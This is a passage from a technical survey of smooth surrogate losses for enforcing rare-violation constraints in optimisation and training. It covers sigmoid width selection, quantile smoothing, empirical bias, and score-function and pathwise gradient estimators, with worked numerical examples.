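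Calibrated surrogates also differ in how tightly a near-minimal loss bounds the error rate. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of statistical theory, lists these bounds. If the shifted hinge loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the error rate is within 0.01 of its own minimum. For the exponential loss, the same 0.01 guarantees only that the error rate is within 0.14, because the bound grows roughly with the square root of the gap in loss. Guaranteeing an error rate within 0.001 of its minimum would require an exponential loss within about 0.0000005 of its own. When scores can be large, the error guarantees in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) are also better for the hinge than for the squared or exponential loss.

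Calibration doesn't keep the violation rate below a limit, because it concerns where the surrogate's minimum lies, not how large its values are. The shifted hinge multiplied by 0.001 is still calibrated, because its minimum hasn't moved, but an average loss of 0.001 could then mean that every case breaks the rule slightly.

The 0-1 loss is the wrong target when violations are rare, because it counts a missed harmful request and a false alarm equally. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and no request's content makes it more likely than not to be harmful. A monitor that allows every request then has the lowest possible error rate, 0.1%, but misses every harmful request. Minimizing a calibrated surrogate leads to the same monitor.

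### Calibrated surrogates with flat regions

Calibration is harder to achieve when a decision has several stages. In *On Fisher Consistency of Surrogate Losses for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Laha, Chapagain and colleagues (2025) study rules that choose a patient's treatment at each of several visits. The estimate of a rule's benefit uses only patients whose treatments matched the rule at every visit, so the objective contains a product of indicators. A surrogate is consistent, the counterpart of calibrated, if maximising it also finds the best sequence of treatments. Because the goal is to maximise benefit, the natural surrogates are concave, mirror images of the convex losses above.

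Many concave surrogates that are consistent for one visit, including the exponential, are inconsistent for two. Suppose that after first treatment A the doctor can choose between second treatments with total benefits of 10 and 1, and after first treatment B between two with total benefits of 8 each. The best plan is A followed by the option worth 10. But Laha and colleagues prove that the exponential surrogate ranks first treatments by the square of the sum of the square roots of these benefits. A scores $(\sqrt{10}+\sqrt{1})^2\approx 17$ and B scores $(\sqrt8+\sqrt8)^2=32$, so the surrogate picks B. The score includes the benefit of the second-best option, even though a doctor following the best plan would never use it.

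Laha and colleagues work out exactly which surrogates are consistent among those that multiply one non-negative factor per visit. In effect, the factors after the first must closely resemble the original step. Smooth functions can do this, but every consistent one they know of has plateaus where the gradient nearly vanishes. They show how optimizers get stuck on these plateaus using a toy problem with seven patients, a single visit, three treatments and two parameters. The best attainable value was about 3.26. From two of six starting points, both plain gradient descent and Adam, a popular variant with momentum, ended up on a plateau with a value of about 2.29. Changing the learning rate or running longer didn't help. Adam reached the best region from all six starting points once each update used a single random patient, which made the gradient noisy.

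A safety rule that must hold at every step of a run is also a product of indicators, one per step. The proofs cover only treatment choices, but the plateaus come from the shape of the surrogates, so they would remain in other applications.

### How close to 0 or 1 is close enough

If bounded surrogates approximate the count, the natural worry is how far off they can be. Khatti and colleagues use a theorem about this for fair classification. Their models make a yes-or-no decision by comparing a score with a threshold, and the quantity of interest is the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions. Let $D$ be the size of the true gap and $D_s$ the size of the gap when a surrogate replaces each decision. The surrogate takes values between 0 and 1 and is symmetric around one half. The theorem is:

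$$\text{if every } s(g_i)\in[0,\gamma]\cup[1-\gamma,1] \text{ with } \gamma<\tfrac12,\ \text{ then } D\le D_s+\gamma.$$

The constant is slightly too small. Suppose one group has only positive decisions, all with surrogate value 0.95, and the other only negative ones, all at 0.05. Then $\gamma=0.05$, the surrogate gap is 0.90 and the true gap is 1, a difference of 0.10. The slip is in the proof, which rescales the surrogate from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$ without doubling $\gamma$. Adding up the largest possible error for each case gives the corrected bound

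$$D\le\frac{D_s+\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

For small gaps the two nearly agree. With $D_s=0$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the published bound is 0.050 and the corrected one 0.053.

Either version is nearly useless when violations are rare. Suppose a designer wants two groups' violation rates to differ by at most 0.001, and the surrogate gap is exactly 0.001. With $\gamma=0.05$, the true gap could be 0.054, more than fifty times the limit.

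For a single violation rate, the main risk is excess caution. Every violation adds at least 0.95 to the surrogate's total, so limiting the average to 0.001 keeps the true rate at or below 0.00105. But safe cases can add up to 0.05 each, so a model that never breaks the rule could have an average of 0.05, fifty times the limit. A plain sigmoid falls to 0.001 on a safe case only when the margin reaches −6.9. The theorem's condition must also hold for every case, and a near miss at the boundary has a sigmoid value of about 0.5, so the condition fails for any useful $\gamma$.

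The smoothed step can underestimate the violation rate. Deep in the safe region it levels off slightly below zero, at about $-\mu/4$, or −0.0025 for $\mu=0.01$. This offset cancels in a difference between groups but not in a single rate. If 3 cases in 1,000 are deep violations and the rest are deep in the safe region, the average is about 0.0005, which is under a limit of 0.001 even though the true rate is 0.003. So $\mu$ must be much smaller than the limit.

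Khatti and colleagues required each group's rate of positive decisions to be at least $\delta$ times the other's, as in the "four-fifths rule" of US employment law, where $\delta=0.8$. They ran experiments on records of law students (16,638 training examples) and the Adult dataset (26,048). With the unscaled smoothed step, the true ratio almost reached the target, but with the unscaled sigmoid it fell well short. Multiplying the margin by 50, which narrows the band over which the surrogate rises, brought the true ratio close to the target for both surrogates.

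The range of the scores probably explains the sigmoid's failure. The networks output numbers between 0 and 1, so if the threshold is 0.5, the margin lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and its sigmoid between 0.38 and 0.62. Even if a model accepted everyone in one group and no one in the other, the surrogate ratio would be at least 0.61, which satisfies a constraint with $\delta=0.6$.

Accuracy at $\delta=0.8$ was 90.1% for the law students and 81.4% for Adult, compared with 89.1% and 75.6% for always giving the more common answer. When Khatti and colleagues added a second fairness constraint on Adult, accuracy dropped to 75.7%, so the model that met both limits (to within 0.001) was barely more accurate than always giving the same answer. Each training run on Adult took 380 minutes with the smoothed step and 217 with the sigmoid. There is good evidence that a sharp bounded surrogate can enforce a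 limit accurately, but it comes from common events, since the positive label applied to between 11% and 92% of each group in the training data.

### Surrogates that never undercount

If a surrogate is never below the indicator, as with Entesari and Fazlyab's, an average surrogate value under $\varepsilon$ guarantees a violation rate under $\varepsilon$ on the same cases. This holds whether or not the surrogate is calibrated.

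Extending the guarantee to new cases requires a stricter limit in training. Rigollet and Tong do this for a classifier that must keep one kind of error below a limit while making as few of the other kind as possible. The classifier is a weighted vote among $M$ simple ones. With $n$ examples of the class that the limit protects, they hold the average surrogate below

$$\varepsilon-\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt n},\qquad \kappa=4\sqrt2\,L\sqrt{\log(2M/\delta)},$$

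where $L$ is the steepest slope of the surrogate and $\delta$ is now the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. For the shifted hinge, ten simple classifiers and 95% confidence, $\kappa$ is about 13.8. At a limit of 0.1, the stricter limit becomes positive only above roughly 19,000 examples. At 0.001 it takes about 190 million.

The choice of surrogate matters here even without sampling error. Rigollet and Tong's scores lie between −1 and 1, and at a margin of −1 the logistic loss is still 0.452 and the exponential loss 0.368. No classifier with such scores can bring the average of either loss below 0.1, but the shifted hinge loss can reach zero.

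Rescaling the margin before applying the surrogate reduces the overcounting, but no convex bound eliminates it. In the running example with a limit of 0.001, the exact solution is to aim at −3.09. The shifted hinge at its best width, which amounts to a limit on CVaR, requires aiming at −3.37, where the true violation rate is 0.0004. The exponential at its best width requires aiming at −3.72, where the rate is 0.0001. This order holds in general. *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (Cao and Zavala, 2020) notes that the exponential bound is always at least as conservative as the hinge bound, and that the shifted hinge is the tightest convex bound of its kind.

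Their own surrogate, SigVaR, gives up convexity to get closer. With $\tau$ for the width and a second parameter $m>0$, it is

$$s(g)=\max\left(\frac{2(1+m)}{m+e^{-g/\tau}}-1,\;0\right).$$

SigVaR equals 1 at the boundary. A violation counts for between 1 and $1+2/m$, and a safe case counts for nothing once its margin is below $-\tau\log(2+m)$. All the overcounting comes from near misses in the band between that margin and the boundary, and from the excess of up to $2/m$ on violations. With $\tau=0.02$ and $m=100$, the band in the running example is 0.09 wide, and SigVaR overstates the rate of 0.001 by less than 0.0004. However, its slope is very uneven, reaching 25 inside the band and almost vanishing just past the boundary. Cao and Zavala's solver became unstable as the function sharpened, so they start from the hinge solution and sharpen the function in stages.

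Two examples show how much money a conservative surrogate can cost. In the first, a farmer divides land between wheat, corn and beets, and the chance of missing a profit target must be at most 5%. The exact solution earns $86,431 on average, the SigVaR solution $85,472, and the hinge solution $76,455. The hinge solution earns less because it is stricter than required, missing the target in only 2.2% of scenarios. In the second, the chance that a gas flare causes excess heat at ground level must also be at most 5%. The hinge design costs $121,170 and the SigVaR design $109,488.

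The third example is a wind turbine that is allowed to exceed a load threshold in up to half of all scenarios. SigVaR produced 8.9% more power than the hinge bound, worth about $83,000 a year. When Cao and Zavala lowered the turbine's limit to 5%, the gain vanished, and both methods did no better than forbidding overloads in all 230 scenarios. The same may happen at stricter limits, such as one in a thousand. Using the surrogate only for the gradient, and an exact count of violations to check the limit, avoids some of the surrogate's bias.

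The smooth bound can also apply to a whole policy instead of to single cases. Dal Torrione, Park and Forastiere (2026), in *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference*, look for the policy that treats the fewest people while reaching a target average outcome, when treating one person can affect others nearby. The margin $g$ is the target minus the policy's average outcome, and the surrogate joins two parabolas over a buffer of width $\tau$:

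$$s(g)=\begin{cases}1 & g\ge 0\\ 1-2(g/\tau)^2 & -\tau/2<g<0\\ 2(1+g/\tau)^2 & -\tau<g\le-\tau/2\\ 0 & g\le-\tau.\end{cases}$$

The objective adds this penalty, with a weight above 1, to the share of people treated, so missing the target always gives a higher loss than treating everyone. But the penalty is flat for $g>0$. If an optimiser starts from a policy that misses the target, its only gradient comes from the share treated. Following that gradient reduces treatment, which will often make the miss worse.

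The buffer also leads to more treatment than necessary. In simulations, the best policy reached the target by treating 32% of people. With data on 200 groups of ten, the learned policy treated 46% on average and met the target in 98.4% of the simulated datasets. With 2,000 groups, it treated 37%. Some of that excess arises because the buffer has to allow for noisy estimates of the outcome. Dal Torrione and colleagues therefore tried a buffer that is narrower for policies with more precise estimates. At 200 groups, this cut treatment to 41% and met the target slightly more often, in 99.6% of datasets.

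## Setting how sharp the surrogate is

The surrogate $\sigma(g/\tau)$ divides the margin $g$ by a width $\tau$ before applying the sigmoid, and a smaller $\tau$ brings it closer to the violation indicator. Khatti and colleagues multiplied the margin by 50, which sets $\tau$ to 0.02. The surrogate rises from 0.05 to 0.95 between margins of $-3\tau$ and $3\tau$ and is nearly flat outside this band, so a narrow width leaves most outcomes with almost no gradient. A wide width gives nearly every outcome a gradient, but the quantity being differentiated is then less closely related to violations.

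### The trade in numbers

The robot that aims 3.09 units short of the forbidden zone has a violation rate of 0.0010, and the derivative of that rate is 0.0034. Numerical integration gives the following values for the surrogate and its gradient, where the gradient is computed by differentiating the surrogate at each draw.

| Width $\tau$ | Average surrogate | Draws within $3\tau$ of the boundary | Average gradient | Relative variance, one draw | Typical scatter, 1,000 draws |
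|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 46% | 0.056 | 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 5.6% | 0.021 | 6.1 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.0019 | 0.63% | 0.0056 | 110 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.23% | 0.0039 | 400 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 0.00104 | 0.10% | 0.0035 | 930 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.00100 | 0.02% | 0.0034 | 4,900 | 220% |

The last column is the scatter divided by the average gradient in the same row. At $\tau=0.5$ the gradient is steady but more than six times too large, and at $\tau=0.01$ it is correct on average but too noisy to be useful in a batch of 1,000.

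The bias in the surrogate's value determines where training stops. If the designer holds the average surrogate at 0.001 with $\tau=0.5$, the robot has to aim at −4.44, where it enters the zone about five times in a million runs, roughly 200 times less often than the designer specified. With $\tau=0.1$, it aims at −3.14, and the true violation rate is 0.00084.

The bias in the gradient is harder to see in this example because there is only one parameter, so only the gradient's size can be wrong. With many parameters, its direction can be wrong too. The true gradient of the violation rate is the density of outcomes at the boundary times the average of $dg/d\theta$ over those outcomes, whereas the surrogate averages over its whole band. At $\tau=0.5$, the runs that contribute most stop 1.35 units short of the zone, and actual violations supply about 2% of the gradient. At $\tau=0.1$, the runs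 that contribute most stop 0.06 units short. Suppose braking later makes a car slightly safer on dry roads and much less safe on ice, and only the icy runs come near a collision. A wide surrogate could then teach the car to brake later.

A short calculation explains the variance column. Let $f$ be the density of margins at the boundary. For small $\tau$, the average slope of the surrogate is about $f$ and the average squared slope is about $f/(6\tau)$, so

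$$\text{relative variance of one draw} \approx \frac{1}{6\tau f}.$$

$6\tau f$ is also roughly the share of draws within $3\tau$ of the boundary, so the typical error of a batch is about one over the square root of the number of draws in that band. At $\tau=0.1$, a batch of 1,000 has 2.3 such draws on average, which gives an error of 66%, close to the 63% in the table. At the two widest settings, this rule overestimates the error.

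As the width $\tau$ increases, the bias grows as $\tau^2$ for small widths, while the variance shrinks as $1/\tau$. The width that minimises the mean squared error is proportional to $N^{-1/5}$ for $N$ draws, so halving this best width takes 32 times as many draws. In the example, the best width for 1,000 draws is about 0.14, and the typical error is around 70% of the true derivative. With 100,000 draws, the best width is about 0.06 and the typical error is about 10%.

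Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *IF-CPS*, which traces a controller's violations back to the demonstrations it learned from. The slope of their penalty is a sigmoid, and they describe a narrow band as precise but noisy and a wide one as smooth but less able to tell demonstrations apart.

### Empirical bias

The scatter in the table is the true scatter, computed from the known distribution. In practice, people estimate it from the same batch as the gradient, and with a narrow surrogate that estimate is usually far too low. Suh and colleagues call the resulting problem empirical bias. A random quantity $z$ has $(\beta,\Delta,S)$-empirical bias if there is an event $\mathcal{E}$ with

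$$\Pr(\mathcal{E})\ge 1-\beta,\qquad \big\|\mathbb{E}[z\mid\mathcal{E}]-\mathbb{E}[z]\big\|\ge\Delta,\qquad \big\|z-\mathbb{E}[z\mid\mathcal{E}]\big\|\le S \ \text{ whenever } \mathcal{E} \text{ occurs.}$$

In words, $z$ nearly always stays within $S$ of a value that is wrong by at least $\Delta$. Their standard example is a random variable that equals 0 with probability $1-\beta$ and $1/\beta$ with probability $\beta$. Its mean is 1, but it is almost always 0, so it has $(\beta,1,0)$-empirical bias.

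With $\beta=0.001$, the variance is 999. About 90% of the time, a batch of 100 draws is all zeros, so the sample mean and sample variance are both 0. Otherwise, the average is 10 or more. The estimate is unbiased in the usual sense, because the rare large values exactly balance the common zeros, but no batch of 100 has an average near 1. Suh and colleagues also prove that a small $\beta$ forces the true variance to be large. It is at least $\big((1-\beta)\Delta-\beta\|\mathbb{E}[z]\|\big)^2/\beta$ when the term in the outer brackets is positive. Here, that lower bound is 996.

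Narrow surrogates behave like this number. Suh and colleagues study friction, which reverses abruptly when a sliding object changes direction. Many simulators replace the jump with a steep ramp. As the ramp narrows, the true variance of the gradient grows in inverse proportion to the ramp's width, but the variance measured from a fixed number of samples falls to zero because no sample lands on the ramp.

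In the running example, a straight ramp from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 has a slope of 100 inside the band and 0 elsewhere. About 3.4 draws in 100,000 fall inside the band, so the gradient is exactly 0 for every draw in 97% of batches of 1,000. In the remaining 3%, the batch average is at least 0.1, which is thirty times the true derivative.

A low measured variance is a warning here because the gradient and its variance are estimated from the same few draws. A batch that misses the band gives a small gradient with a small error bar, while one that hits it gives a large gradient with a large error bar. Trusting the batches with lower variance therefore means trusting those that missed the band, and methods that choose between gradient estimators by measured variance make the same mistake. The effect goes beyond slower training, since Suh and colleagues found that training settles in different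 solutions, as if the function really had a jump. The number of draws in the band is a better check, because a low variance is believable when many draws produced it.

### Smoothing the quantile instead of the probability

Part of the difficulty comes from working with a probability, which is squeezed between 0 and 1 and flattens out at both ends. Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter (2019), in *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation*, constrain a quantile of the margin instead. The violation rate is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when the $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile of $g$, the level that the margin stays at or below with probability $1-\varepsilon$, is at most zero. For the robot and a limit of 0.001,

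$$\Phi(\theta)\le 0.001 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \theta+3.09\le 0.$$

The left side has a slope of 0.0034 at the solution and 0.0000015 at $\theta=-5$, while the right side has a slope of 1 everywhere. The probability is almost flat deep in the safe region, so an optimiser that starts there takes a large step towards better performance and overshoots into violation.

A quantile computed from samples has kinks, because the sample that defines it changes as $\theta$ moves. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues smooth it with a step function $s_\tau$ that rises from 0 at $-\tau$ to 1 at $\tau$. They define the smoothed quantile $q$ as the solution of

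$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_\tau(g_i-q)=\varepsilon,$$

and require $q\le0$. Differentiating this equation gives the gradient:

$$\frac{dq}{d\theta}=\frac{\sum_i s_\tau'(g_i-q)\,\dfrac{dg_i}{d\theta}}{\sum_i s_\tau'(g_i-q)}.$$

This is a weighted average of the samples' margin gradients, with weights that add up to 1. The band is centred on $q$ rather than on the boundary, so it moves with the samples and always contains at least one of them if $\varepsilon N$ is not a whole number. Adding a half to one side of the equation handles the whole-number case. The gradient can't vanish merely because the current policy is very safe or very unsafe.

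Their first test was to maximise $x$ while keeping $x^2-2+\xi$ at or below zero with 95% probability, where $\xi$ is standard normal noise. When the constraint was written as a quantile, a standard solver took 6 iterations whatever range of $x$ it searched. When it was written as a probability, the solver took 6, 36 or 14 iterations depending on the range, and with no bounds on $x$ it stopped at a point that violated the constraint.

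In a larger test that involved choosing shares of 25 reinsurance contracts, the probability and quantile versions nearly always reached the same solution. But the probability version took many more iterations and diverged in three of the runs with 2,000 or 5,000 samples. The advantage of the quantile version is therefore mostly that it reaches the solution more reliably and in fewer iterations.

Smoothing also improved the solutions. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues compared their method with an integer program that counts violations exactly, using a packing problem with 20 items and ten weight limits that had to hold together 95% of the time. With 100 samples, the smoothed method earned an average profit of 5,829 and took 9 seconds, while the integer program earned 5,806 and took 90. With 10,000 samples, the profits were 5,842 and 5,819, but the integer program reached its ten-minute limit,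 which may explain part of the gap. The researchers attribute the improvement to using the whole sample and not just a count of which cases pass.

All these tests allowed violations 5% of the time. At a limit of 0.001, the quantile is harder to estimate because only about ten of 10,000 draws lie above it. In the running example, the 99.9% quantile of 10,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.09 before smoothing. An error of that size means the true violation rate could be anywhere from about 0.0007 to 0.0014. With fewer than 1,000 draws, the estimate depends almost entirely on the worst outcome.

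### Starting wide and sharpening

A wide surrogate gets gradient signal from more outcomes, but a narrow one is more accurate, so many methods start with a wide surrogate and gradually narrow it. In *Data to Controller for Nonlinear Systems*, Hendriks, Holdsworth and colleagues (2021) plan control actions for a pendulum on a rotating arm that must stay within 270 degrees of its centre position with 95% probability. They start the sigmoid's width near 1, solve the smoothed problem roughly, multiply the width by a constant below 1 and continue from the last solution. That solution can break the limit once the surrogate is sharper, so they loosen the limit just enough to allow it and let the optimiser tighten the limit again. Their printed algorithm updates the width with a minimum where it needs a maximum, so an exact implementation would drop to the final width in one step.

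Gradual sharpening also protects the optimiser, which is why Cao and Zavala sharpened SigVaR in stages. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) notes that SigVaR's first derivative grows in proportion to $1/\tau$ and its second in proportion to $1/\tau^2$. Cutting the width $\tau$ tenfold therefore makes the curvature up to 100 times larger.

When training draws fresh outcomes at every step, theory suggests how fast to shrink the width. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2025), in *Low-thrust Interplanetary Trajectories with Missed Thrust Events*, plan a spacecraft's route so that it still reaches its target with a given probability if the engine fails for a while. At each step $k$ they draw one engine failure. A mission scores 1 if it hits the target exactly, and the score falls in a straight line to 0 at a distance

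$$r_k=\frac{a}{b+k^{1/3}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The width is ten times smaller after about a thousand steps and a hundred times smaller after a million. Balancing bias against variance explains the exponent. This ramp lies entirely on one side of the target, so its bias is proportional to $r$. Setting a squared bias of $r^2$ against a variance of $1/(rk)$ gives $k^{-1/3}$. A sigmoid is symmetric about the boundary and has a bias proportional to $\tau^2$, which gives the slower $k^{-1/5}$ found above.

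If the width shrinks faster than $1/k$, for instance as $1/k^2$, the expected number of draws that ever land in the band is finite, and training eventually stops receiving any signal from the constraint. Even with the slow schedule, Carpentier and colleagues ran into a flat region, where a recovery plan that misses the target by more than $r$ scores 0 whatever small change they make to it. They therefore compute each recovery by aiming exactly at the target, and use the ramp only to score the result.

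Moving the band is another way to reach more outcomes. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, train a sampler to find failures that occur between once in ten thousand and once in a billion tries. With the margin $g$ used here, their surrogate is $\sigma((g+u)/\tau)$. The shift $u$ starts at 5 and falls to 0, so the sampler first learns to find outcomes that come near failure. In the running example, a shift of 1 would centre the band on a level that 1.8% of runs exceed, instead of one that 0.1% exceed.

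They warn that too small an initial shift makes even the first target hard to reach, while too large a shift wastes sampling effort on irrelevant outcomes. Final widths between 0.04 and 0.1 worked well in their experiments. Much narrower widths made training unstable, particularly when failures fell into several separate regions. They use the surrogate only to train the sampler and compute the failure probability with the exact indicator, so the width doesn't bias the final estimate.

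Peña-Ordieres and colleagues argue against the usual practice of shrinking the width to zero. With a fixed sample, some smoothing makes the probability estimate more accurate because it removes noise specific to that sample. In one of their tests with 1,000 samples, the solver got stuck in spurious local minima from three of ten starting points when the width was 0.1, but not when it was 1. The width that just met the limit also fell as the sample grew, from about 1,628 with 200 samples to 554 with 5,000 in the reinsurance problem. So the width can keep shrinking as new outcomes arrive, but on a fixed dataset it should stop at a positive value.

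### Choosing a width from the margins

A width has the units of the margin, so 0.1 may be wide for one rule and narrow for another. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues start at twice the standard deviation of the sampled margins, measured at a solution that satisfies the rule in every sample. They then solve the problem, measure the violation rate on a large fresh sample, and adjust the width by bisection, narrowing it if the rate is below the limit and widening it if the rate is above. Their step function reaches 0 and 1 at $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so their width of 2 blurs the boundary about as much as a sigmoid with $\tau=0.4$. In the running example, the search would begin near the second row of the table.

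Widening the sigmoid makes the solution more cautious only if near misses outnumber slight violations, as they normally do when violations are rare. The surrogate then overstates the violation rate, because it adds more for the near misses than it subtracts for the slight violations. If violations instead cluster just past the boundary, a wide sigmoid understates the rate.

For rare violations, the standard deviation mostly reflects ordinary runs. The spread of the tail is more relevant. If the density of margins near the boundary falls by a factor of $e$ every $\ell$ units, a sigmoid with a small width overstates the violation rate by a fraction of about

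$$\frac{\pi^2}{6}\left(\frac{\tau}{\ell}\right)^2.$$

With a width of $\ell/3$, the surrogate therefore overstates the violation rate by about 18%. One can estimate $\ell$ without observing any violations by averaging how far the largest 1% of margins exceed the 99th percentile. In the running example, this gives $\ell \approx 0.34$ and a width of 0.11, and the surrogate overstates the rate by 23%. The error is larger than 18% because a normal tail keeps getting steeper.

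One can also choose the width $\tau$ based on the near misses that training must not ignore. At a distance $m$ from the boundary, the sigmoid is steepest when $\tau$ is about $0.65m$. *Learning of Uplink Resource Allocation with Multiuser QoS Constraints* (2025), on sharing radio capacity between users, sets a minimum slope at a given margin and searches for the narrowest width that provides it. If no width provides that slope, the method uses the width that gives the steepest slope.

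If the width is too small, gradients from the safety term stay close to zero for many training steps and then spike, and runs that differ only in their random seed reach different results. With fewer than about ten draws in the band per batch, the typical error is above 30%, whatever the measured variance.

When the width is too large, the average surrogate is far above the counted share of violations, or keeps falling while that share stays the same. The penalty may also be too weak to prevent small violations. *Safety Game* (2025), which selects a language model's answers under a cap on risk, uses a sigmoid penalty and acknowledges that it tolerates slight violations when the rest of the objective improves enough. With a maximum penalty of 1 and $\tau=0.1$, moving from the cap to 0.1 above it raises the penalty from 0.50 to 0.73, so any gain in helpfulness worth more than 0.23 outweighs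 the increase.

Computing the gradient on one large batch at the current width, and again at half that width, tests for both faults. If the direction changes by more than noise can explain, the width is still distorting the gradient. If the direction stays the same and only the scatter grows, narrowing further doesn't help. Sometimes no width avoids both faults. With 1,000 draws in the running example, getting ten into the band takes a width of about 0.25, but at that width the average surrogate is 2.6 times the true violation rate.

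## Estimating gradients when outputs are sampled or jump

A smooth surrogate fixes only one factor in the chain rule, $s'(g)$. The other factor, $dg/d\theta$, can also fail. A language model samples discrete tokens, so its finished answer can't be differentiated with respect to its parameters. A simulated ball's landing point jumps when the ball goes from hitting a wall to just clearing it. In such systems, the violation rate usually still changes smoothly with the parameters, but its gradient has to be calculated differently.

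### Adding up the unsafe actions

If a policy chooses among a few actions and the unsafe ones are labelled, a program can compute the gradient exactly by adding up the unsafe actions' probabilities and differentiating the total. *SafeAdapt* uses the total probability of the safe actions, $S$, as a surrogate for whether the most likely action is safe.

The link between the two is a threshold. Suppose there are $k$ safe actions, but an unsafe action is the most likely, with probability $u$. No safe action then exceeds $u$, so $S\le ku$. Since $u\le 1-S$, it follows that

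$$S\le\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If the total probability of the safe actions is above a threshold, the most likely action must be safe. With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 0.75. A lower total doesn't determine whether the most likely action is safe. For example, a policy with probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05 on the safe actions and 0.40 on the unsafe one has a total of 0.60, but its most likely action is safe.

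Passing the threshold is enough only if the robot always takes its most likely action, as *SafeAdapt* assumes. A policy with $S=0.76$ passes, but if it samples its actions, it picks an unsafe one 24% of the time. Over ten such states, it avoids unsafe actions in all of them only 6% of the time. For a policy that samples, the limit should apply to $1-S$, the probability of an unsafe action.

*SafeAdapt* finds a box of parameter values around a safe policy within which $S$ stays above the threshold at every state that has an unsafe action. It then clips each training update back into the box. One test used Frozen Lake, a 4×4 grid with holes in the ice. Ordinary policies retrained on a new layout stayed safe in only 10% of episodes on the old one. A penalty on changing important parameters raised this to 60%, and the box raised it to 100%. All three methods reached the goal on the new layout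 in all ten runs. But *SafeAdapt* needs a list of every state with an unsafe action, which restricts it to small worlds.

### The score-function estimator

A sum over whole runs or answers has too many terms, but sampling can replace it. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability of an outcome $y$ and $\mathcal{H}(y)$ the judge's verdict. Because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla p=\sum_y \mathcal{H}(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\mathcal{H}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

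The last expression is an average over outcomes, so a program can estimate it from a batch of samples, using what is called the score-function estimator. The verdict enters only as a number, so the rule doesn't have to be differentiable. For a language model, $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. For a robot, the log-probability of a run also includes terms for the physics of the environment, but these don't depend on $\theta$, so their gradient is zero.

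In the running example, the stopping point $x=\theta+w$ is normal with mean $\theta$, so the gradient of its log-density is $x-\theta=w$. The estimator averages $\mathbf{1}\{\theta+w>0\}\,w$, whose expected value is the true derivative, $\varphi(\theta)$.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions for the estimator to be unbiased. The probabilities must change smoothly with $\theta$, and the range of possible outcomes must not depend on $\theta$. The paper's counterexample is a variable drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$. The variable's mean is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient of the mean is $\tfrac12$, but the estimator gives $-\tfrac12$. If a robot drew its speed this way, using the estimator to train it to drive more slowly would raise its top speed, $\theta$.

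Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from the verdict reduces the noise without adding bias. The reason is that probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

With the baseline $b$ set to the violation rate, training makes each sampled violation less likely and each sampled safe outcome slightly more likely. At $\theta=0$, where half of the robot's runs enter the zone, a baseline of 0.5 cuts the variance of a one-draw estimate from 0.34 to 0.09. When violations are rare, $b$ is close to zero and has almost no effect. The baseline for a draw must not depend on that draw's outcome, so a program should compute it from other draws.

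### The pathwise estimator

The pathwise estimator needs to know how the noise produced the outcome. Write the outcome as $x(\theta,w)$, where the distribution of $w$ does not depend on $\theta$. For a loss $f$,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x(\theta,w))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x(\theta,w))\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[f'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\Big].$$

The score-function estimator measures how the probability of a fixed outcome changes with the parameters, while the pathwise estimator holds the noise fixed and measures how the outcome changes.

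The extra information can remove a lot of noise. In the running example, if the loss is the margin itself, every draw gives a pathwise gradient of exactly 1, so the variance is zero. The score-function estimator is also right on average, but at $\theta=-3.09$ its one-draw variance is about 11.5. Using the margin of a noise-free run as the baseline, which is how Suh and colleagues choose theirs, reduces the variance to 2.

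The pathwise estimator can have higher variance than the score-function estimator when the loss is steep. Mohamed and colleagues note that the pathwise estimator's variance is bounded by the square of the loss's steepest slope. Suh and colleagues found that it was the noisier estimator with stiff contacts and with a double pendulum, where small changes grow at every step. The variance bound they prove for the score-function estimator grows with the length of the run and the number of controls, but not with the slopes.

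The first equals sign in the derivation swaps differentiation and averaging, which is valid for continuous losses with moderate slopes but, as with the violation indicator, not for losses that jump. A loss that combines a slope with a jump is more deceptive than a pure step. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives an example in which the aim is to maximise the average of

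$$-\tfrac12\theta^2+\mathbf{1}\{\theta+w\ge0\}.$$

The pathwise gradient is $-\theta$, so training settles at $\theta=0$ and appears to have converged. The true gradient is $-\theta+\varphi(\theta)$, so the maximum is near $\theta=0.37$. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (2018) derives an unbiased version of the pathwise estimator for models whose jumps lie only on the boundaries between smooth regions, as in programs with if-statements.

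### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through gradients

A program can't differentiate through a discrete choice, but it can replace the choice with a smooth approximation. An action can be sampled exactly by adding a separate random draw from the Gumbel distribution to each action's log-probability and picking the action with the highest total. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) replaces the pick with a softmax, which returns a blend of all the actions. A temperature $\tau$ controls how close the blend is to a single action.

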